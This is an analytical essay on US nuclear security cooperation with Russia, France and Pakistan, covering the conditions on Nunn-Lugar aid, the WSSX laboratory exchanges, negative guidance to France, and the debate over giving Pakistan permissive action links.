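### Conditions, certificates and waivers

The Nunn-Lugar law did try to restrain the recipients. Before a state could receive help in destroying weapons, the president had to certify to Congress that it was "committed to" six things:

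- spending substantial resources of its own on dismantling or destroying the weapons
- forgoing military modernization beyond "legitimate defense requirements", and not replacing destroyed weapons of mass destruction
- not reusing material or components from destroyed warheads in new ones
- helping the United States to verify the destruction it paid for
- complying with all relevant arms control agreements
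- respecting human rights, including those of minorities

The second and fifth conditions came closest to arms limits, but neither set a numerical limit. The second let the American president decide how much modernization was legitimate, and the fifth only repeated what Russia had promised in other agreements. A state could also be "committed to" a goal without meeting it. In a later version, the U.S. Congress loosened the first condition too, applying it only if a treaty or other agreement required the recipient to destroy its weapons.

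President Clinton made full use of this flexibility. His administration certified all four states every year through fiscal 1997, then dropped Belarus the following year over human rights abuses. It certified Russia despite doubts about its compliance with chemical and biological weapons agreements, relying partly on assurances from President Boris Yeltsin. Critics also pointed to a huge underground complex at Yamantau in the Urals and to the SS-27, a new intercontinental missile. The administration answered that American negotiators had wanted Russia to replace its large multiple-warhead missiles with single-warhead ones like the SS-27. That defence was reasonable, but it shows that the modernization condition did little to restrain Russia.

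Some members of the House wanted stricter terms. In 1996 Representative Gerald Solomon proposed an amendment linking the aid to Russia's conduct in Chechnya, its dealings with Iran and several other matters. The House rejected it by 220 votes to 202. Opponents of the amendment argued that about $400 million a year was too little to change Russian policy, and that stopping the programme would leave more weapons pointed at the United States.

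In April 2002, George W. Bush's administration looked at the same evidence on chemical and biological weapons that Clinton's had and declined to certify Russia under the conditions. This blocked new contracts and stalled many projects, including ones the administration supported, so it asked Congress for the power to waive the conditions. Congress granted a three-year waiver in the defense bill for fiscal 2003 and an unlimited one three years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. The defense bill for fiscal 2008 removed the conditions, and the current text of U.S. Congress' *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* (1991) marks the section that contained them as repealed.

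Bush officials thought certificates and waivers together put useful pressure on Moscow. Finlay and Rojansky found little evidence that the conditions ever achieved their aims. The events of 2002 support this finding, since the main visible result of enforcing the conditions was to delay work that Washington wanted done.

### Did American money pay for new Russian weapons?

The aid might have helped Russia to rearm even without a formal breach of the conditions. If the United States pays for something that Russia would otherwise have bought, Russia can spend the savings on something else. Senator Malcolm Wallop raised this fungibility objection in the original 1991 debate, and Solomon told the House in 1996 that "if we are giving them this money, it is freeing up other money". Donald Rumsfeld voiced a similar concern in January 2001, shortly before he became defense secretary.

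Nunn replied that Russia received equipment and know-how, which it could not convert into missiles. This only partly answers the objection. If the Russian army had already planned to buy a fence, receiving one from the United States would have freed that money for other uses, including missiles, just as cash aid would have.

Supporters of the programme argued that without American help Russia would have kept modernizing and left its old weapons in place. If so, the aid paid for work that would not have happened otherwise and freed very little money for modernization.

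This reply works better for warhead protection than for dismantling. Russia had a treaty obligation to cut its long-range forces and could probably have paid for the cuts, so American money may well have replaced some Russian money there. No treaty required it to put up new fences around its bunkers. The 12th Main Directorate left more than half of its free fencing uninstalled, which suggests that it was not about to buy any. (It may also have lacked the money to install it.)

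Direct budget evidence is missing. Woolf reports the arguments on both sides but no Russian figures that would show money moving from security to new missiles. American spending puts a rough ceiling on how much Russia could have shifted. By January 2002 the Pentagon had spent $1.37 billion on CTR in Russia over about ten years, or less than $140 million a year. In the mid-1990s the United States was spending about $8 billion a year to run its own long-range nuclear forces. Much of the CTR money went to American contractors, who probably charged more than Russian ones would have, so Moscow likely saved less than the United States spent.

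Solomon was right that Russia built new missiles while it was receiving aid. But Russia put a high priority on those missiles and would probably have built them without the aid, perhaps a little more slowly.

### The end of the programme in Russia

By 2012 Russia could afford to guard its own warheads, and it no longer wanted to be treated as an aid recipient. The umbrella agreement, renewed in 1999 and 2006, was due to expire in June 2013. When Washington offered a draft extension with mostly the same terms, Russian officials objected that Americans could inspect Russian sites while Russians had no similar access to American ones. They had also long disliked the liability rules, which originally made Russia responsible for any accident, even one caused by an American contractor. In October 2012 they indicated that they would let the agreement lapse. Some American analysts thought Russia's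 request for more balanced terms was fair.

The agreement expired on 17 June 2013. Three days earlier the two governments had signed a narrower replacement that covered nuclear materials and submarine dismantlement. The Russian defence ministry took no part in the new agreement, so American help with warhead transport and storage stopped. The State Department announced that Russia would "take full responsibility over this mission".

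The remaining work did not last long either. Russia annexed Crimea in early 2014, and some members of Congress tried to block further spending until Russian forces left Ukraine. Late that year Russia told the United States that it would accept no more help securing its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. The defense bill for fiscal 2016 barred new nuclear security contracts with Russia unless the energy secretary issued a waiver.

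In 2026, the warhead programme survives mainly in the fences, alarms, railcars and training centres the Americans left behind, and in the Russians who learned to run them. Russia has been responsible for maintaining the equipment since 2013. The United States lost its right to visit the sites that year, so it cannot directly check whether the equipment still works.

Arms limits lasted longer than the aid. New START, a 2010 treaty that capped each side's deployed long-range warheads at 1,550, stayed in force after CTR ended in Russia. Moscow suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, and they had no successor ready. Russia therefore accepted treaty limits on its deployed forces for most of the period from 2013 to 2026, while refusing American help in guarding its warheads.

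### How far CTR was assistance without arms limits

Russia's arsenal was only partly constrained. START and New START limited long-range weapons in service, but neither capped the number of short-range warheads or of stored warheads of any kind. CTR improved security for both of these uncapped groups, so the United States gave a great deal of help in securing weapons with no binding limit on how many Russia could keep. After the 2008 repeal, the aid no longer depended on a presidential certification either.

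American help for Russia's long-range nuclear force arrived alongside limits on that force. Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar law four months after START was signed. A Soviet leader who wanted to dismantle weapons had asked for the help, and Congress believed the money would speed up disarmament. Supporters relied on the missile and submarine totals whenever they had to defend the budget. Persuading Congress to spend $2.3 billion on guarding Russian warheads would have been much harder if Russia had been expanding its arsenal. The 2003 ban on helping most operational sites shows that American officials were uneasy about strengthening usable forces even when the arsenal was shrinking.

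## How did the weapons laboratories share warhead security without sharing designs?

The American and Russian weapons laboratories mostly shared general methods and worked on equipment outside the warhead. When both wanted the same kind of device, each built its own and let the other test it. The 1994 Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX) agreement limited them to unclassified information and gave each government a veto over every topic. In the 1970s, the United States had used a riskier method with France, commenting on French engineers' ideas without supplying American designs.

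Sharing is difficult because a safety measure has to fit the weapon it protects. In 1992 Sandia began developing an accident-resistant container for Russian pits, the fissile cores of warheads. Its designers needed to know the pits' size and heat output, and either figure could help an outsider work out how a Russian warhead was built. Jerry Freedman, who worked on the project, recalls these "delicate issues" in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023). The roundtable comes from *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a collection of participants' accounts edited by Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos. The donor's designs are also at risk, since an engineer who explains why a container must withstand a certain impact may reveal what breaks first in an American warhead.

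Leaving out the details also has a drawback. Some of what makes a system work is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and can't fully write down. For example, a guard may not learn from an alarm system's manual which alarms to take seriously. The engineers therefore had to spend time together, which gave them more chances to reveal something by accident.

### Negative guidance for France

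In 1989 Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, revealed in *Foreign Policy* that the United States had been secretly helping the French nuclear programme. He had interviewed more than 100 former officials. Part of the help was negative guidance, which means telling another state's engineers whether they are on the right track without giving them the design. History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance* (2011) compares it to a game of 20 questions, in which the French would describe an approach and the Americans would indicate whether it was promising.

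A single yes-or-no answer contains little information, but if each one halves the remaining possibilities, 20 answers can pick out one option in about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576). An experienced designer has usually narrowed the choice to a few options already, so one or two answers might prevent a failed test. The Americans also learn from the questions what the French have tried and where they are stuck. Washington wanted to know more about French forces, according to the strategic analyst Bruno Tertrais in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*.

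US officials used this roundabout method because American law restricted what they could tell France about nuclear weapons. Ullman thought the programme had "almost certainly" broken the law. The George H. W. Bush administration confirmed the cooperation but insisted it was legal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. Tertrais thinks Washington may have violated the spirit of the law, and at times the letter, until a 1985 agreement gave the cooperation a proper legal basis.

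Only some of the American help to France concerned safety. In November 1971 Secretary of State William Rogers sent the Paris embassy the text of a letter about exchanging nuclear safety information (Rogers (1971), in *Military Relations with France*). Walsh (1974), in *Ballistic Missile and Nuclear Safety Program*, told the defense secretary that by 1974 the safety talks were running alongside help with French ballistic missiles. In the summer of 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, had asked for negative guidance on the trigger of the French warhead. An aide to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said the French requests meant "crossing a line".

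France was an ally, and Nixon wanted its missiles to be a stronger threat to the Soviet Union, so he had little reason to worry if an American hint made a French warhead more effective as well as safer. The same hint to a rival could do real harm. Officials would also find it hard to control such hints. Ullman's interviewees had no confidence that anyone knew what American scientists told French colleagues "over lunch and dinner", according to a briefing by the historian William Burr, extracted in the blog post *US Secretly Aided French Nuclear Program* (2020). Burr found it unclear how much France had gained, though the French kept asking for more (Space Daily).

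### From the test sites to the symposia

American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked closely together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when they measured the size of underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. One method was to bury a cable near the bomb and record how fast the shock wave crushed it. The Soviets worried that the cable would also pick up electromagnetic interference that would reveal something about the bomb.

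Evgeny Avrorin, a senior scientist at the Soviet weapons institute in Snezhinsk, recalls that it was hard even to state this worry without disclosing the secret. The two sides solved the problem by filtering out the high-frequency part of the signal. This worked only because the measurement did not need that part, which contained the sensitive information. Sandia's container designers could not leave out sensitive information in the same way, because they had to account for the size of the pit.

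In December 1992, Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos asked to talk privately about problems in dismantling warheads. Paul White of Los Alamos reported the request to Washington and waited for a reply. Meanwhile, the American laboratories set up a series of symposia on "surety", the field's term for safety and security. The State Department gave permission, and Sandia put $1 million of its own weapons budget into work with the Russians.

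Six Americans met about 30 Russians in Ekaterinburg in July 1993. By the end of September, the laboratories had 40 joint projects under way, worth $500,000 in total. Symposia followed in Snezhinsk and Sarov, the two closed cities where Russia designs nuclear weapons. Both sides saw the meetings as a stopgap until their governments agreed on a more formal arrangement, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

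The meetings also reassured security officials, who saw scientists talk without breaking the rules, according to Rodion Voznyuk of the Snezhinsk institute. When Arkady Brish, a veteran Russian weapons designer, went to lecture at Sandia, his minister told him he could explain the broad approaches but not go into details.

### What WSSX allowed

The two governments signed the WSSX agreement in December 1994, and it took effect in June 1995. It contained no arms limits. The text, US and Russian governments' *Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1994), listed three subjects:

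- the safety and security of warheads while they are being taken apart
- the protection of warheads and their components "through external means"
- what had already appeared in print about warhead design, and what the two countries should allow to appear in future

The two countries were hiding their designs from each other, but they included the last subject on the list because neither wanted a third country to learn how to build a warhead from published papers. The list did not include permissive action links and environmental sensing devices, which are integrated measures. The governments could add subjects only if both agreed.

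A joint steering committee from the energy and defence departments of both countries approved the programme. It decided everything by consensus, so any of the four departments could block a topic. The laboratories could exchange only unclassified information, but the side providing it could mark it "sensitive". The other side then had to limit who saw it and could not pass it to outsiders without permission. Olga Vorontsova of the Sarov institute says most WSSX exchanges were of this kind, too delicate to publish but not secret from the other side's specialists.

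At a workshop in Sarov in June 2000, specialists from Livermore explained that dimethyl sulfoxide, a common solvent, would dissolve high explosive stuck to other parts of a warhead. The Russians said the United States "has given us a gift". They could use this information to make a dangerous job safer without seeing an American warhead. John Ruminer of Los Alamos, who led the American delegation, came home confident that Russian dismantlement procedures were as rigorous as American ones.

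Hardware that also had other uses caused more trouble. In 1996 the two countries also signed the Moscow Protocol, on the science of maintaining nuclear weapons without testing them. Its ground rules for joint science included avoiding direct applications to warheads, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023). The Russians had understood from a meeting with the US energy secretary that they would get modern high-speed computers, but the State and Commerce Departments prohibited the transfer, which caused resentment for years. A computer that can simulate an accident can also help to design a weapon, and nobody could have removed that second use as the filter had removed the unwanted signal in 1988.

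### TOBOS: watching a warhead in its container

The clearest example of the laboratories' method is TOBOS, a project to monitor Russian warheads in their containers. TOBOS is a Russian acronym for "technologies for ensuring the safety of hazardous systems". The project grew out of AMIS, a Russian monitoring system that Sandia had helped develop with VNIIA, a Moscow institute that was Sandia's closest Russian counterpart.

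AMIS was an external measure, meant to detect unauthorized access to a warhead store and keep an accurate count of what was inside. VNIIA tested it in a building in southern Moscow that imitated the routine of a defence ministry weapons store without using classified information. Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets describe the process in *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*. A truck brought in a container and a crane unloaded it. Staff inspected the container, checked its contents, attached a monitoring device and entered it in the inventory. They then moved it to an assigned place in the vault, where the device reported at regular intervals to an alarm station in the building and to another site 15 kilometres away. The building opened for tests in December 1999, and the Americans could work on the whole sequence there without entering a real store.

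Sandia had a comparable system, the T-1, but Russia could not accept American units for its warheads. A monitoring unit sits beside the weapon and sends out signals, so the Russian military would have had to trust that an American unit was not also recording the warhead's radiation or transmitting its location. Russian engineers therefore had to build the equipment themselves.

The Americans could still help with most of the engineering. The two sides shared the concept and the test sites, and worked through faults together. VNIIA tested a T-1 supplied by Sandia, and Sandia tested an AMIS supplied by VNIIA, which gave each laboratory an independent check by people who had built something similar. According to Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA, the tests showed that both systems worked and did much the same job.

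The laboratories kept software code, detailed performance data and the systems' known limitations out of the exchange. A thief who knew what a sensor failed to detect would know how to open the container unnoticed. But this secrecy limited what the tests could prove. A partner who has not seen the code can confirm that a unit reports an opened container, but can't rule out a hidden flaw that a skilled attacker might find. Lending a unit also always gives the borrower some chance to study it.

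TOBOS, which ran during the last five years of WSSX, took AMIS from the laboratory to the military. The 12th Main Directorate, which guards Russia's warheads, offered test sites in the north of St Petersburg, where the engineers tried out versions for a storage building, a truck and a train. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency also took part. Sviridov believes that no other WSSX project actively involved both the weapons laboratories and the military agencies of the two countries.

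Russia seems to have put part of the system into use. Sviridov says that after the project ended, work to implement some of the technologies went ahead at defence ministry facilities. He does not say how many sites or warheads were involved, or make clear whether the complete system ever entered service. TOBOS still got further than the techniques the laboratories developed for showing each other that warheads were being dismantled, which White says the two governments never put to practical use. The difference makes sense, because an alarm on a container helps the owner of the warhead, while a dismantlement check mainly helps the other side.

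### The end of WSSX

When the governments renewed WSSX in 2000, they added a sentence on cooperation in warhead dismantlement that White calls "deliberately ambiguous." Funding increased, more laboratories joined, and much of the new work focused on confirming that warheads had been dismantled.

Several Sandia engineers think this ruined the programme. Richard Smith says it moved toward "an arms control focus", and Robert Huelskamp says it lost its single-minded attention to safety and security. Voznyuk recalls that the authorities rejected joint computer modelling of dismantlement, and that in 2003 politicians told the institutes not to sign any new contracts. The agreement expired in 2005. There were no new projects by 2006, and the laboratories finished the remaining work by 2009, though some accounts put the end in 2007.

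If the engineers are right, mixing arms control into safety assistance can undermine the assistance. But they were attached to the original programme, and there are other explanations. In 2006 the United States proposed additional documents on liability and intellectual property, and the discussions took a lot of time but produced no legal basis for new contracts. Many Americans blame Russia's tightening of security. Liability also caused trouble for Cooperative Threat Reduction, so it would probably have been a problem for WSSX even if the laboratories had kept to fences and fire safety.

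### What the participants credit

Participants mostly credit repeated personal contact. White says that trust "grew out of repeated encounters", some dating back to the 1988 experiment. According to *Nuclear Weapons*, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' online overview of the exchanges, success on such sensitive topics ultimately depended on personal trust. Kassianova and Hecker (2023), in *The Human Dimension*, call these relationships "integral" to the cooperation. This is plausible, since an engineer who has known a colleague for years can more easily tell an ordinary technical question from an attempt to learn secrets. Rady Ilkaev of the Sarov institute also credits the approval of both countries' top leaders, which spared the scientists most of the bureaucracy.

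All of this comes from people who built the programme and were proud of it. Hecker took part in the early visits between laboratory directors. The roundtable includes laboratory staff and sympathetic officials but nobody from the Russian agencies that, according to Vladimir Rogachev of the Sarov institute, "balked" at the agreement. The scientists' accounts are good evidence of how the exchanges worked but much weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because they were badly placed to know whether either side's intelligence service had learned something it shouldn't have.

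Russia was also unusually open at the time, and its institutes were short of money. Yuri Barmakov, who ran VNIIA, admits that its first motives were "curiosity and materialistic interest", and that even modest contracts were a great help. Voznyuk denies that money was the main reason. By the early 2000s Russia was becoming both richer and more guarded, and either change could have reduced its interest in the exchanges, so the timing doesn't show whether money was the main reason.

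The laboratories worked out their procedures in the 1990s, when the two presidents met regularly and Washington paid for much of the work. WSSX ended in the following decade, when relations were cooler. Vorontsova goes furthest, saying that WSSX demonstrated sensitive cooperation "in the absence of political friendship", which is too strong given this history.

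## What nuclear security help did Pakistan get?

The United States reportedly spent almost $100 million between 2001 and 2007 to help Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons and laboratories. The money paid for fences, sensors, detection gear, helicopters and training, but no warhead components. American officials also debated giving Pakistan permissive action links (PALs) and decided against it. Pakistan says it later built its own.

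Pakistan was a distrusted partner of the United States rather than an adversary. Washington formally considered it a "major non-NATO ally" and relied on it during the war in Afghanistan. But Pakistan had accepted no arms limits and had never joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement in which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1998 the UN Security Council called on India and Pakistan to stop developing nuclear weapons, but both continued. In *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, a study for Congress, Kerr and Nikitin (2016) estimated that Pakistan had about 110 to 130 warheads, roughly double their estimate from eight years earlier.

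### Tests, a coup and September 11

The United States cut off military and financial aid to Pakistan after learning in 1989 that the country had assembled a warhead, and it added sanctions when Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, according to an earlier edition of the same study, *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (Kerr and Nikitin 2008). After the tests, the Clinton administration discussed sharing security techniques with Pakistan. However, it still hoped to persuade Pakistan to give up its weapons, and helping to guard them would have suggested that Pakistan could keep them.

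Two events in 1999 added to the worry. During fighting with India around Kargil, in Kashmir, the Pakistani military began preparing nuclear missiles, according to former Clinton administration officials. Feroz Khan, who used to work for Pakistan's nuclear command, disputes this. Then in October General Pervez Musharraf seized power. Arms Control Wonk describes a newspaper article from that year which argued that the coup showed the need to declassify basic information about PALs. These coded locks would have been only a partial answer to a coup, because they stop a unit that doesn't have the code but not a new ruler who takes over the people who do.

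Khalid Kidwai, an artillery officer, took charge of protecting Pakistan's new arsenal. By his own account, he knew nothing about the nuclear programme when he started. He ran the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages the weapons, for about 15 years. Sanger (2009) writes in *Nuclear-armed Jihadis*, a magazine article based partly on an interview with him, that Kidwai had to learn nuclear safety from the Americans without teaching them how to neutralize the arsenal.

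One of Kidwai's first problems was Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a scientist who had worked on Pakistan's centrifuges and on the reactor that was to make its plutonium. Mahmood told associates that the bomb belonged to the whole Muslim world. His colleagues grew alarmed, and he had to take early retirement in 1999. In August 2001 he and another retired scientist met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan and discussed nuclear weapons. American intelligence on the meetings was vague, and Kidwai insists that "nothing went anywhere". Still, the meetings took place about three years after Kidwai's team began its work, and physical security at a laboratory would not have prevented them.

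After the attacks of September 11, American officials feared that the Taliban or al-Qaeda would go after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The Pakistani government worried that the United States might strike the arsenal if Pakistan refused to help against the Taliban. Musharraf reportedly had the weapons moved to at least six secret new locations. Pakistan was hiding them partly from the United States, which was offering to help guard them. Musharraf also named protecting the weapons as one of his reasons for siding with Washington.

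### What the money bought

*U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) revealed the programme in the New York Times on 18 November 2007. Officials from the Energy and State Departments had designed it, drawing heavily on the American work in Russia, and the administration had put the money in secret parts of the federal budget. Much of the money went on physical security, such as fencing and surveillance systems, and on equipment for tracking nuclear material that left a secure area. Pakistan also received helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment, and some of its staff trained in the United States. The programme was also paying for a training centre in Pakistan, which was due to open in 2007 but was "nowhere near completion" that November.

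Grotto and Hammer's *Nuclear Security Cooperation Between the United States and Pakistan* surveys press reports and expert accounts of the cooperation from 2000 to 2009. It adds to the list intrusion detectors, identity-checking systems and a model for a personnel reliability programme, which screens nuclear staff for loyalty and mental stability. Neither the survey nor the Times report mentions a cap on Pakistani weapons as a condition of the help.

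The screening was meant to guard against insiders like Mahmood. Kidwai told Sanger that about 70,000 people worked in the nuclear complex, about 2,000 of them with "critical knowledge". His officers monitored employees' bank accounts, foreign trips and contacts with extremists. If one in a hundred of those 2,000 were willing to help outsiders, that would be 20 people. Robert Gates, the US defense secretary, told Sanger that no vetting system was entirely reliable and that the CIA's own lie detector tests had missed spies.

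The programme was small, at about $17 million a year. All known American aid to Pakistan over the same period came to roughly $10 billion, about a hundred times the programme's total cost. Finlay and Rojansky put that cost at more than $100 million, but they also count work against nuclear smuggling. The United States separately installed radiation monitors at Port Qasim in Karachi, which could detect stolen material leaving the country but did not protect warheads in storage.

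External measures suited the way Pakistan was thought to store its weapons. Samar Mubarakmand, a Pakistani weapons scientist, has said that each weapon is kept in three or four parts at three or four places. Separate storage makes it hard to launch a weapon by accident or steal a complete one. But as Kerr and Nikitin point out, it may also make the fissile core easier to remove, and it gives thieves more sites to choose from. A PAL would not protect a bare core, because the lock works by keeping a complete weapon from being armed. Guards and sensors may therefore have been more useful to Pakistan than locks in peacetime, though locks would have become more useful in a crisis, when crews might assemble the weapons and move them.

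### What Pakistan confirmed

Most of the Times story relies on American officials who would not be named, including the total cost, the secret budget lines and the decision on PALs. People who spoke openly supported some of the rest. Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, said in a television interview that same month that the United States had spent "considerable time" working with the Pakistani military on the security of its nuclear weapons.

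Kidwai acknowledged receiving "international" help in a presentation in late 2006, a year before the story appeared. Dawn's *Top N-official in US* (2006) reported that he was in Washington that October to speak at think tanks. When the Times asked Musharraf around 2005 about the American equipment and training, he replied that he didn't know the details, and that Pakistan allowed no "foreign intrusion" in its facilities.

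The day after the story came out, the Pakistani Foreign Office called it distorted and exaggerated. But in the same statement, which appears in Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), it confirmed cooperation "in the nature of rudimentary training and ideas". It said Pakistan had also received basic equipment for tracing nuclear material, to stop smuggling at ports and other exits. It did not mention the helicopters or the cost. In 2008, Air Commodore Khalid Banuri of the Strategic Plans Division similarly described the help as "rudimentary equipment and some training".

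In November 2009 another Foreign Office spokesperson said that Pakistan had never held talks with American officials on the security of its arsenal. The 2007 statement is more believable because it was awkward to admit in Pakistan and agrees with what Banuri and Armitage said.

The Times had known about the programme for more than three years. The Bush administration had argued that publishing too early could hurt the effort to secure the weapons, and the editors had agreed to wait. The White House dropped its objection in November 2007, after the newspaper said it was looking at the subject again. CJR's *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007) criticises the delay, partly because NBC had broadcast the main point in February 2004 and Steve Coll had described the plan in the New Yorker two years later. The delay therefore can't have kept the programme's existence secret,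 but it may have spared Musharraf some trouble, since he faced strong and sometimes violent anti-American opposition.

### The legal case against sharing PALs

The administration debated whether to offer Pakistan PALs just before Secretary of State Colin Powell flew to Islamabad in the autumn of 2001. Many of the government's nuclear experts favored the offer because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was among the most exposed to terrorists. State Department officials and others replied that the transfer would be illegal.

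The first legal argument against helping Pakistan came from the Nonproliferation Treaty. Under Article I, the United States has promised not to assist any "non-nuclear-weapon State" in making or acquiring nuclear weapons. The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Russia, France and China meet that definition, but Pakistan is legally a non-nuclear-weapon state even though it has nuclear weapons. American technical advice that raised no treaty problem when given to Russia would therefore raise one if given to Pakistan.

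It is less clear that a lock counts as help in making a weapon. Pakistan already had the bomb, and a PAL does not make a bomb explode. But Pakistan was still producing warheads, and an American who explained how to build a lock into each new one would be taking some part in its manufacture. George Bunn, who helped draft the treaty as a US government lawyer, told CJR that its text was unclear on the point. However, he was "reasonably confident" that other American laws and international agreements prohibited such help, and he thought the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of states that coordinate their nuclear exports, would never approve it.

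The Atomic Energy Act separately bars officials from giving another country Restricted Data on nuclear weapons unless the two governments have a formal agreement that allows it. The United States had no such agreement with Pakistan, and the drawings for a modern PAL would almost certainly have contained Restricted Data.

According to CJR, American officials could in practice often share equipment that had some use besides nuclear weapons, such as fences and radiation detectors, which can also protect a power station. Permissive action links (PALs) make nuclear weapons safer, but officials could not share them because they have no other use.

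### Was the law decisive?

The officials quoted in 2007 said the administration had decided against sharing PALs for legal reasons. Ding does not think the legal reasons were decisive, and gives more weight to the difficulty of sharing a complex device without exposing sensitive designs.

The history of the programme gives Ding some support. According to Sanger and Broad, a legal analysis after September 11 found that aiding Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme would break both international and American law, even if the aid was only protective gear. The administration then supplied protective gear for six years, so it had evidently found a reading of the law that allowed fences and helicopters. It might have looked harder for one that allowed locks if it had wanted to share them. The United States had also found a way to advise France on its warheads when American law restricted what it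 could say.

The lawyers had a stronger case against giving Pakistan locks than against giving it fences. Coll told CJR that some officials also worried about Iran. The United States was accusing Iran of violating the Nonproliferation Treaty, and its position would have been weaker if it seemed to ignore the treaty itself by breaking the rules to help Pakistan.

Harold Agnew, the former Los Alamos director, dismissed the legal objection as "nonsense". He was right that refusing to share left Pakistani weapons less well protected than they might have been, but he did not address the argument about Iran or explain how to describe a modern lock without describing the weapon around it. Some officials feared that PALs would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, and changing the law would not have removed that fear. The law probably ruled out handing over hardware, but it was much less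 of a barrier to discussion.

### The kill switch

Pakistan might have refused the locks anyway, because its officials suspected that American technology inside their warheads would contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable the weapons.

The suspicion was technically reasonable. A PAL is designed to disable a weapon, and in some American models too many wrong codes set off a small explosion that wrecks the warhead's insides. A Pakistani engineer who received a sealed unit could test that it opened to the right code, but could not easily rule out that it would also respond to an undisclosed signal. Even if the unit had no hidden function, its American designers would have known exactly how it could fail. Sanger writes that the Pakistanis would "undoubtedly" have been right to expect a device for tracking or disabling their weapons, though he gives no evidence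 that anyone planned one.

Pakistanis also had reason to think some Americans would like to use such a switch. Condoleezza Rice told the Senate in January 2005 that the administration had "noted" the problem of Pakistan's weapons in the event of an Islamist coup and was "prepared to try to deal with it". According to Sanger, officials in Washington ran an exercise every few months on what to do if terrorists got hold of a Pakistani weapon. During these exercises, the military's special operations command loaded soldiers into aircraft. In 2010 Gates said the United States had no intention of taking over any Pakistani weapons. The following year American commandos killed bin Laden in Pakistan, which started a public debate there about whether they could also reach the arsenal.

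A full set of drawings would have largely settled the matter, because Pakistani engineers could have used them to check the circuits or build the lock themselves. But American officials were least willing to share the drawings. According to Feroz Khan, the Americans wanted information about the design of Pakistani weapons, while Pakistan wanted only the concept of the lock. The Americans could not have fitted a modern lock without that information, but a government that moves its weapons to keep them hidden will not give it to a foreigner.

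### Did Pakistan get the idea anyway?

Reports differ on whether Americans helped Pakistan design its own locks. Arms Control Wonk took the Times story as proof that the United States had not shared PAL technology. But two weeks before that story, Robert Windrem of NBC had reported that in 2003 the United States secretly gave Pakistani nuclear scientists technology and training to develop PALs. He told CJR that American and Pakistani sources had described "table top" discussions of how the locks work, and that a former senior CIA official had confirmed the help. Grotto and Hammer write that a committee of American and Pakistani scientists had already met in 2000 to help Pakistan create secure codes for its arsenal.

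Pakistani officials deny this. Kidwai told Sanger that he had sent his own engineers to develop a Pakistani version, which Sanger calls "Pak-PALs", and that it was as safe as the American one. Nobody would tell Sanger what part the United States had played, if any.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Times's sources said that the United States had in the past shared "ideas — but not technologies", but didn't make clear whether they meant with Pakistan. Windrem calls the distinction "basically a semantic argument", since a country that can build a bomb can build a lock. If American scientists explained the logic of a PAL and Pakistani engineers then designed one, it would be true both that the United States transferred no device and that Pakistan built its own. This is the most likely reading, but it relies heavily on one reporter's unnamed sources.

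"PAL" also covers a wide range of devices. Kidwai has argued that such locks are far simpler than the weapons and missiles Pakistan had already built. That is true of a combination lock on a casing, but less obviously so of a tamper-resistant lock deep inside a warhead. Pakistan has not published enough to show which kind it has.

### Confirming that the help worked

Pakistan was often unwilling to show the Americans how or where it used their equipment, because inspections could expose weapons secrets. Inspectors who visit a sensor's bunker learn the location of a weapons site, and checking a detector in a laboratory may reveal how much bomb fuel the laboratory makes. Banuri called American access to the weapons facilities a "red line". Another Pakistani official said in 2009 that his country would "pick and choose" only security measures that were not intrusive.

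According to Sanger, Kidwai accepted the money and sent in progress reports, but American auditors asked without success to see how Pakistan was spending it. A former official from the programme told the Times that everything had taken longer than it should, "and you are never sure what you really accomplished." Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former intelligence chief at the Energy Department, admitted in 2009 that there was little transparency about the spending, but still called it "money well spent". He may have been right, since security measures can work even if no American has seen them, and at $17 million a year the programme did not have to prevent much to justify its cost. But he was judging its value without the evidence an auditor would want.

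Kidwai saw no reason to accept American lectures on nuclear security. He pointed out that in 2007 the US Air Force lost track of several of its own nuclear weapons for 36 hours and flew them between bases unguarded. Foreign Policy In Focus' *How Not to Handle Nuclear Security* makes much the same point about the American record. The comparison is a fair reply to the lectures, but it isn't evidence of how secure Pakistan's bunkers are.

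American officials nevertheless kept saying they were confident in Pakistan's nuclear security. Two intelligence assessments in November 2007 judged the arsenal safe under current conditions. Yet Admiral Michael Mullen, the top American military officer, told senators in 2009 that "we're limited in what we actually know", and a regular participant in the Washington exercises told Sanger that the United States could not say exactly how many weapons Pakistan had. The laboratories were even harder to assess, because their staff could understate how much material they had produced. American officials seem to have based their confidence mostly on how seriously Pakistani officers took the subject, and only slightly on inspecting their work.

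In the summer of 2009, American intelligence picked up signs that the Pakistani Taliban might have obtained a nuclear weapon, or more likely a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Dawn, summarising Sanger's later book *Confront and Conceal*, reports that President Obama ordered a nuclear search team to travel to the region. Pakistani officials at first dismissed the intelligence, then carried out their own search and told the Americans that nothing was missing. Washington had no independent count of the weapons to check this against.

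### After the Bush programme

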